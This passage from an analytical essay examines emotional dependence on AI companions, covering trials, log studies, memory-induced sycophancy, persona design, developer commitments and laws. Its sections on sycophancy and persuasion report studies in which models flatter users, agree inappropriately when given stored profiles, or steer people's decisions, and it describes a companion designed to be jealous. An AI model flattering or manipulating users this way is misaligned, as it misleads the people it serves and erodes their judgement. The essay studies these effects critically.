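| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency.

Wanting rose for 68.2% of people, and liking fell for 41.1%. If these changes were independent, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would be in the "dependency" group by chance. The actual figure is lower, at 23%, because liking and wanting tended to move together. So the 23% doesn't show that a special process was at work in nearly a quarter of users.

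The main classification also ignores the size of the changes, so a tiny drop in liking counts as much as a large one. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and someone who was mildly sorry to finish an enjoyable study could be placed in the group. The classification doesn't require that a person lost control of their use or suffered from it.

Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative, since chance and the end of the study affect all of them. For this, the researchers used the *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology:

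number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the dependency pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. When people who talked about their emotions with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, the difference was one more person in every 11, or about 9 points.

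| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold chatbot | 23 | 12 to no limit |
| Warm chatbot and emotional topics against cold chatbot and politics | 11 | 7 to 34 |

The intervals here are estimated from the published *p* values. The first has no upper limit because the data are barely compatible with no difference. The second result is firmer, but "harm" here means a pattern of answers on two scales, which is far less alarming than lost sleep or lost friends would be at the same number needed to harm of 11. The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health.

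### What conversation logs show

Logs record what people said at the time, so they don't depend on memory or on what users are willing to admit in a survey. *From Reliance to Overreliance* presents a taxonomy of relational risks with 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. After the researchers removed pure role-play, five annotators applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a median score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

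At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories. Five histories contained about 61% of the messages that showed overreliance-related behaviour, so an average would poorly describe both those five users and everyone else.

The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, together made up 62% of all instances. Both are also typical of an ordinary, harmless bond, so the 63.2% doesn't mean that most users relied on their companions too much. The list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm comes from counting similar things under both headings.

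The researchers then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored each detector with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and *recall* (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At least one version of the detector reached a satisfactory F1 of 0.70 or more on 12 of the 14 behaviours. Every version missed all cases of the two rarest: users saying they no longer need to talk to other people, and users returning compulsively to the AI. These are among the most worrying behaviours on the list, but the first occurred only five times and the second only once. Compulsive return may also be easier to detect from when someone opens the app than from what they write.

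The tests used one real case for every four other messages, but real cases are much rarer in practice. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall in such a test wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages, so 10,000 messages would contain about 140 real cases. The detector would find 126 of them and wrongly flag about 247 other messages, so its precision would fall to 34%. Ordinary conversations might produce fewer false alarms, because half of the other messages in the tests showed a different overreliance behaviour and were deliberately hard to tell apart from real cases.

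Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published 25 classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five of them test whether a whole conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If any of these five flags the conversation, narrower classifiers test for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "sweetie".

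In the version that reads messages one by one, a single yes marks the whole conversation, so long conversations are prone to false alarms. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of messages, it will wrongly mark 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of conversations with 100 messages. Attached users probably have longer conversations, so these false alarms could be mistaken for a finding about attachment. Phang and colleagues adjust for this in a separate analysis, and present the classifiers as a way to describe patterns, not to judge individuals. They also linked logs to survey answers from 4,076 users, and the two sources broadly agreed.

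*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for any one kind of distortion. The researchers mostly couldn't tell whether the distortion had happened, though some users said they regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude's permission for every decision over six months would show up as many unconnected conversations.

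Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore mistake these conversations for successes.

Laboratories also test the chatbots themselves. OpenAI has a set of test conversations that checks whether a model's replies break the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. The test can detect replies such as pleas for the user to stay, but it can't show whether users have become attached to a chatbot whose replies follow the policies.

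### A study to separate effort, fit and memory

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial that varies both persona writing and memory and then measures users' attachment to the AI.

Participants first answer questions about the kind of conversation partner they like and are matched with people who gave similar answers. The researchers then randomly assign one person in each matched set to write a persona. A second person receives the same text, and a third gets the default chatbot. Half the people in each of these three conditions have memory switched on. Participants use the chatbot for eight weeks and are paid only for filling in surveys, so they choose how much time to spend talking to it.

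Suppose that average attachment on a 100-point scale came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Memory off | Memory on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a persona | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Received a matched user's persona | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| Default chatbot | 38 | 40 | 39 |

- **Effort** is the difference between writing a persona and receiving one: 47.5 − 43 = 4.5 points.
- **Fit** is the difference between a matched persona and the default: 43 − 39 = 4 points.
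- **Memory** is the average difference between the two middle columns: 3 points.

Memory adds 5 points for people who wrote a persona and only 2 for those who didn't, so in this example each feature increases the other's effect. Trials that vary only one feature would not show this.

The comparisons have confounds. A persona will usually suit its writer a little better than it suits a stranger with similar tastes, so researchers should ask both people how well it suits them and check whether the difference in attachment remains among pairs who give similar answers. Even then, the difference could reflect the sense of control and self-expression that writing brings, as well as the effort. The second comparison is more confounded, because people may write personas that are warmer than the default, and warmth had much larger effects than memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A fourth group could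 receive a persona written by a randomly chosen stranger. Comparing this group with the one given matched personas would better estimate the effect of fit.

In the ninth week, everyone loses access to their chatbot, knowing that it will come back. A random half get an equally capable blank chatbot instead, to test whether people miss the service or their particular chatbot. In short daily surveys, participants report how they are sleeping and coping, and whom they turned to after anything upsetting. This is the best test of emotional dependence, and it would also show whether some people sleep better or see more of their friends without the chatbot.

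### How many people it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of *d* = 0.3 requires about 180 people per group, and an effect a third as large, *d* = 0.1, requires about nine times as many (1,600).

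For a harm that people either suffer or don't, the formula uses the average risk *p* in the two groups. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (difference in risk)² = 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900

| What the trial should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of writing a persona, *d* = 0.3 | 180 in each of 3 persona groups | 540 |
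| Effect of writing a persona, *d* = 0.1 | 1,600 in each of 3 persona groups | 4,800 |
| Effect of memory, *d* = 0.1 | 1,600 with memory and 1,600 without | 3,200 |
| Memory adding 0.1 more for writers than for default users | 3,200 in each of 6 combinations | 19,200 |
| Persona writing raising a harm from 2% to 3% | 3,900 in each of 3 persona groups | 11,700 |

The same participants can count toward several rows, since everyone belongs to both a persona group and a memory group. But these totals assume that nobody drops out and everyone follows the instructions. If a quarter of the people told to write a persona type only one line and it has no effect on them, an average effect of 0.1 shrinks to 0.075, and each group needs over 2,800 people instead of 1,600.

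A rise from 2% to 3% would mean one more person harmed for every 100 users (a number needed to harm of 100), or 100,000 more among ten million users. Kirk and colleagues' trial, with 2,028 people, was far too small to detect a rise of this size. Paying 11,700 participants the $110 base pay that Guingrich and Graziano offered for three weeks would cost about $1.3 million.

### The ethics of the study and the case for company data

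This trial would try to make some people attached to a chatbot and then take it away. Kirk and colleagues faced a milder version of this ethical problem. They obtained ethics approval and consent, and gave participants a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers. At the end, they explained the study's aims and offered resources on human–AI relationships. In the final survey, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

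Studies usually protect vulnerable people by excluding them. But these are the people most likely to be harmed, so a reassuring result might apply only to people at low risk. Researchers could instead agree on a stopping rule in advance, start with a small, closely monitored group, and expand the trial if nothing goes wrong.

The withdrawal week needs particular care because Do and colleagues found distress among users after companies removed companions. People should be able to refuse it or end it early. Leaving out those who refuse would bias the results, because the most attached users are the most likely to refuse. But refusals are easy to record, and they also measure separation distress. Researchers also have to decide what happens to the characters afterwards. Deleting them could hurt people, but leaving them running would continue the exposure whose risks the trial was meant to assess.

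The best argument for running such trials is that companies already give these features to millions of people without monitoring each of them for harm. A careful trial with consent seems no worse, as long as participants face no more risk than ordinary users do.

Companies could also answer some of the questions more safely. They often release a feature to a random subset of users first, which amounts to a randomized trial with enough people to detect rare harms. Those people chose the product, and some have used it for years, so the results would apply to the long relationships that paid trials can't reproduce. Companies would have to invite users to answer surveys and link the answers to the logs, as Phang and colleagues did, because logs alone don't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends.

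Outsiders currently have access mostly to totals. Platformer reported in October 2025 that, by OpenAI's estimate, 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The percentage depends on where OpenAI set the threshold, and it doesn't show whether those people had memory switched on, had written a persona, or were attached before they did either. OpenAI could check all three in its own records, which outside researchers can't see.

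## Which design choices are risk factors

A risk factor precedes a harm and makes it more likely, rather than just identifying people who were already likely to suffer it. Yellow fingertips, for example, precede lung cancer and are associated with a much higher chance of it, but they aren't a risk factor in this sense. Smoking causes both, so cleaning the fingertips doesn't reduce the chance of cancer.

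Persona editing could be like yellow fingertips. Suppose that 6% of lonely users and 1% of other users come to some harm, whatever settings they choose. Suppose also that 60% of the people who write a persona are lonely, compared with 20% of those who don't. The share who come to harm is then

writers: 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1% = 4%

non-writers: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

Users who write their own AI personas could suffer twice as often as other users, even if removing the persona editor would help none of them. This figure is hypothetical, but people who doubt their own competence seem keener to build things themselves, so a pattern like this could easily occur.

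Random assignment rules out this explanation, which is why the trials of memory and warmth are important. Most other features haven't been tested this way, and developers still have to decide whether to offer them. It makes sense to weigh the evidence that a feature is harmful against what users would lose without it. Removing a feature that few people would miss requires less evidence of harm than removing one that millions find useful.

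### Does attachment harm people?

The argument's last premise is that the added reliance tends to harm users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the most cited evidence in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. About 12% said they used chatbots mainly for company, and this group reported lower well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively (β = −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25).

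The difference in well-being was larger among people who were readier to confide in chatbots. Readiness to confide was associated with slightly higher well-being among people who had come for other reasons (a slope of 0.08), but with lower well-being among those who had come for company (a slope of −0.30). This result rests on roughly 130 people. When the researchers instead identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship, which covered about half of the sample, the difference between the slopes shrank from −0.38 to −0.11 and was no longer significant.

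The same calculation is less alarming for intensity of use. More intense use went with higher well-being for most users (a slope of 0.30), and for those who came for company the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31). Intensity was the survey's closest measure of attachment, since five of the seven questions about it concerned emotional connection to chatbots and their place in daily routines. On this evidence, a stronger connection doesn't go with lower well-being, even among people who want company.

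Disclosure could also be a result of distress rather than a cause, since people who are suffering have more suffering to disclose. In the chats that users donated, 60.8% of the high-disclosure conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish what caused what, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal direction. The article also says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the paper's tables, the link between intensity and well-being was more positive for people with fewer close friends and relatives.

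*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) applies causal-inference methods to Reddit posts, which brings it somewhat closer to a causal test. Companion users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also expressed more grief and focused more on other people. In 18 interviews, users described emotional validation and practice for social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. These methods can adjust only for differences that show up in the posts, so a breakup that someone never mentioned could still explain both why they started using a companion and why their posts became more despairing.

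There is also evidence of benefits. The Khazanah Research Institute cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. A secure base should have that effect, but relief after a conversation doesn't show that people cope better a month later.

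Both sets of findings could be right about different people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. Some of these users ended up better off, some worse and some about the same. Interviews can't show whether the AI amplified their emotional states, because people who are doing badly often go on doing badly anyway. But the idea fits the month-long trial in which neither warmth nor memory changed average emotional or social health.

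Chatbots may also replace human advice. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, both the control group and people whose chatbot had memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which suggests that repeated use was responsible. People whose chatbot worked from an intake survey did not show the same decline, and ended the trial more comfortable asking experts than the control group was (*d* = 0.29). The researchers suspect that a chatbot using survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

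The fourth premise has little support as a claim about the average user. De Freitas told Boles about a narrower and better-founded worry, that attached users become vulnerable to what the company does. On this view, a bond with a chatbot does no harm until the company disrupts it.

### Stored profiles and agreeable models

Memory could also harm users without making them attached. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people who need correcting. Storing a user's opinions gives a model more opinions to agree with.

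*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to test whether a user's history makes models agree too readily. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice about situations in which the person might be at fault, with and without the students' histories. A memory profile distilled from the conversations raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

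Users are often right, so a model that agrees with them more often isn't necessarily worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The team at Meta wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each suited to one of 953 fictional users, and sent them to 14 models with different text placed before the messages.

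| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

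The first row is a rise from roughly 22% to 29%, judging by the rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues give for different kinds of user. The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This range suggests that developers can remove most of the problem through training.

The placement of the profile also mattered. Software that inserts saved facts next to the latest message may produce more flattery than software that keeps them at the top of a long chat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction or warranted disagreement. They call their study a stress test because its users were fictional and its messages were designed to elicit flattery, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

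*PersistBench* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in a control experiment on five models. Emptying the memory substantially reduced sycophancy across 200 test cases, but models still failed about 30% of them. That figure may be too high, because the grading model could see the stored beliefs and may have mistaken answers that happened to match them for sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls the problem "memory-induced sycophancy" and tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses retrieved memories when it should. That seems a better goal than forgetting everything. A chatbot should remember that a user is allergic to nuts, but set aside her belief that her sister is jealous when she asks who started the argument.

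### Do people rely more on a chatbot that knows them?

A model's agreeableness matters for reliance if it makes people come back. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. There is separate evidence that profiles make models more agreeable. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same study, and the effect of profiles on trust through agreeableness is probably much smaller than either effect alone.

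Two experiments tested directly whether tailoring changes decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparably good pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered, compared with 35.0% when it did not, a difference of 24 points (95% interval about 12 to 36). Matching the AI's manner to the person's personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

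People who received tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. A questionnaire about attachment wouldn't detect this kind of reliance. The experiment doesn't show overreliance, because any ranking was defensible. But a company or an advertiser might prefer one defensible answer to another, so the effect could matter for products such as the "financial memories" that ChatGPT began to offer in June 2026.

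*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found no detectable effect of tailoring or warmth on whether an assistant persuaded people to reject expert advice. The 407 participants read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. In the tailored versions, the assistant explained its points with analogies from the person's job or hobbies. Most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it afterwards, whichever version they talked to.

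One kind of tailoring only changed how a subject was described, such as explaining flood barriers to an accountant in terms of balance sheets, while the other gave people a reason that applied to them, such as telling someone saving for retirement that a stock suits cautious savers. If this difference explains the results, profiles that record what people want and fear are the greater concern, and a list of hobbies is fairly harmless. An assistant can also be a risk without any profile, since the plain assistant in the second experiment reversed most people's decisions with no information about them.

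### Grading the features

The table grades seven design choices, with relationship-seeking behaviour first for comparison. "Good" evidence comes from randomized trials or controlled tests of models. "Fair" evidence comes from real events, or from experiments that changed several things at once. "Thin" evidence consists of users' accounts or reasoning from similar products.

| Design choice | How it could harm | Evidence | Users most exposed | What users lose without it | Milder alternative |
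|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking behaviour | Users want more contact than they enjoy | Good for attachment, but no effect found on health | People who discuss their feelings | Company that many like | A friendly manner without claims to have feelings |
| Memory on by default | The model agrees too readily | Good for agreement; good that a month of it adds little attachment | People seeking advice about a conflict | Not having to repeat themselves | Ask first, and leave the profile out when the user needs a frank opinion |
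| Unprompted recall of emotional disclosures | Draws people back to painful subjects, or into confiding more | Thin | People in distress, teenagers | The sense that something remembers their troubles | Wait until the user returns to the subject |
| Personas that claim needs or jealousy | Guilt about leaving or seeing friends | Fair | Minors, isolated people | Drama in fiction and role-play | Only in characters that adults write, and never when the user is leaving |
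| Levels and "growth" rewards | Pay users in progress for time spent | Thin | Minors, compulsive players | A little fun | Milestones that don't depend on daily use and never expire |
| Paid memory | Turns a bond into a reason to keep paying | Thin | Attached users with little money | Storage that fees help to fund | Former subscribers can still read and export what they stored |
| No export or deletion | Makes leaving costly and a shutdown worse | Fair | Long-term users | Nothing | A readable export, and deletion that works |
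| Unannounced persona changes | Sudden loss of a partner | Fair for distress, thin for the value of notice | Attached users | Quick safety fixes | Notice and a period of overlap, except in emergencies |

Memory is a risk factor mainly because of how it affects the model's answers. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, arguing that it speeds up attachment. The large trials give little reason to expect a cap to help much, and under a cap someone who has already described an assault would have to describe it again. Leaving the user's profile out of requests for frank advice would address the effect on answers, which is better documented, and would have fewer drawbacks.

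Unprompted recall gets a low grade because the trials barely tested it. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, told their models not to mention the information they had about users. A companion that opens a conversation with "How are you feeling about your dad today?" does something quite different, which could help or harm the user depending on the day. A developer could easily test this feature by varying whether the user or the companion raises a sensitive subject first and keeping everything else the same.

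The evidence on jealous and needy personas is indirect. Relationship-seeking behaviour raised attachment in the month-long trial, but the trial didn't test jealousy by itself. Jealousy also gives users a reason to see less of other people, which ordinary warmth does not. It seems to matter who wrote the character. A novelist who writes a jealous husband to argue with has chosen that trait, whereas xAI chose it for users of Ani, a companion it released in 2025. Ani's instructions made her extremely jealous, and she unlocked new content as an affection score rose.

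Charging for memory and not letting users export their data harm users after they have formed a bond with the AI. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that subscriptions, memory limits and service changes can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. They recommend memory that users control, portable data, and both emotional and technical support for users who want to leave. Their evidence comes from posts by people who were already struggling, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

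The last row needs a qualification. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change was abrupt, and negative posts rose less on the ChatGPT forums than on the Replika ones. This is consistent with advance notice reducing distress, but Replika users had also lost a romantic partner rather than a pleasant assistant, which could explain the whole difference.

### When features combine

Companion apps usually combine several of these features, and adding up their separate effects could give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect. In the Meta experiment, a profile followed by a personal conversation produced about half as much extra agreement as the profile alone. Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive on its own, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

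Warmth and memory could reinforce each other by making a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But a cold manner isn't a reliable safeguard. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which agreement increased users' trust when the model was less friendly, perhaps because praise from an unfriendly model seems sincere. A user who writes a blunt character to keep himself honest may still be flattered, and may believe the flattery because the character is blunt.

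A more predictable combination pairs a feature that creates bonds with a decision that breaks them. If *a* is the share of users who are attached, and *h* is the share of attached users whom an abrupt change seriously hurts, then

share of all users hurt = *a* × *h*

In an invented example, 2% of a model's ten million users are attached to it, and an update hurts 10% of them, or 20,000 people. If a warmer model doubles the number of attached users, the same update hurts 40,000. Neither the team that made the model warmer nor the team that shipped the update would see the problem in its own data, because the warmer model hurt nobody when it came out and the update was no harsher than the last one. A company that wants to offer deep relationships therefore has more reason than others to give notice of updates, provide exports and keep old versions running.

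### What developers promise

The main developers have written commitments about dependence, though these mostly concern what a model says. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, directing them to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. A revision in October 2026 organized the document around five values, including human agency and care. It also treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that user values. These principles can conflict when a lonely user asks the model to play a possessive boyfriend.

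Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This test handles persona editing better than a uniform rule would, because it allows the same character for one user and not for another. But it is hard to apply within a single conversation, which doesn't show how the person's life is going.

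Companies have made limited promises about continuity. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT the following February, about two weeks after announcing the date. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was the loss to users who value particular models, but the promise doesn't require the company to keep those models available to users.

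The companion company Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. This restricted who may use the product, and adults kept the same features.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), was one of the first laws on the subject. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, which compares it with an earlier New York law, S-3008C.

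According to a state Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the California law would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the schedule that keeps people playing slot machines. The enacted law omits this requirement, so levels and growth rewards remain legal.

China's rules on humanlike AI services address dependence most directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a ban on excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence and damaging their real relationships. Providers may not continue a conversation to obstruct a user who wants to leave, which seems to rule out a character who begs the user to stay. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from an AI and, where possible, give notice before closing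 a service. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a provider to stop.

| Law | Dependence | Memory | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Break reminders for known minors | No rule | No rule on who may write them or how they may change |
| New York S-3008C | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human | Part of the definition of a companion, without limits on its use | No rule |
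| China's Interim Measures | Ban on inducing it | Users can copy and delete their chat history | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |

None of these laws regulates persona editing by adults or requires notice when a company changes a character. New York's law comes close to naming memory as a risk, because it defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction. But the law requires only reminders and a crisis protocol.

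European data protection law gives users rights to delete their personal data and to export the data they have provided. Under regulators' guidance, the export right doesn't cover data a company has inferred, so a user might be able to export every message but not the summary a model wrote from them. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It could apply to an AI companion that exploits a lonely user, but a court would need proof of both the manipulation and the harm.

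Shi and colleagues criticize the focus on companion products because people often start confiding in an assistant they opened for another purpose. They consider California's definition reasonably broad but want it to clearly include general-purpose assistants. China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. Someone who first asks an assistant for help with an email and later confides in it every night could cross that boundary unnoticed.

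### The autonomy objection

Most people who use these features are adults, and many know they are talking to an AI. They have chosen a comfort that others find strange. People also love horses, football clubs and the dead, and nobody asks a widow to prove that talking to her husband's photograph does her good. Writing a character is close to writing fiction, so a rule against jealous characters would interfere with what people may imagine in private.

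Restrictions would also do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. Without an AI companion, someone who is housebound may spend the evening alone rather than with friends. The evidence that people suffer when companies take companions away is also better than the evidence that companions make them suffer. China's rules forbid virtual partners only for minors, but Doubao and Qwen withdrew user-created characters from everyone, and some of those who grieved were adults whose companions the rules would have allowed.

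This is a strong case against banning persona editing for adults, but a much weaker defence of defaults, because someone who has never opened the settings hasn't chosen anything. A company has to set some default, and most people keep it. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that when one American company enrolled new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, though employees were free to decide either way. If recall of emotional disclosures is on by default, users who would dislike it may never learn that they can turn it off, whereas if it is off by default, adults who want it could turn it on with one tap.

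An opt-in can still pressure users if the companion character presents it. "Don't you want me to remember you?" makes a memory setting a test of affection, so the software should ask in plain words, outside the character's voice. Choosing a relationship is also different from choosing to make it hard to end. An adult can reasonably write a boyfriend who sulks when she goes out, but she should still be able to delete him from a menu that doesn't involve the character.

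The appeal to autonomy is weakest for minors, because it assumes a capacity for judgement that the law doesn't expect of them in other matters. Shi and colleagues cite the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They said the chatbot presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did. We can't tell from one case what caused a death, but an AI's claim to be a child's closest confidant has no benefit that would justify waiting for a trial.

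Protecting minors can also reduce adults' privacy. California's break reminders apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. China prevents this by requiring providers to identify minors, for example by verifying ages, but adults may then have to prove their identity to a company that stores their most private conversations.
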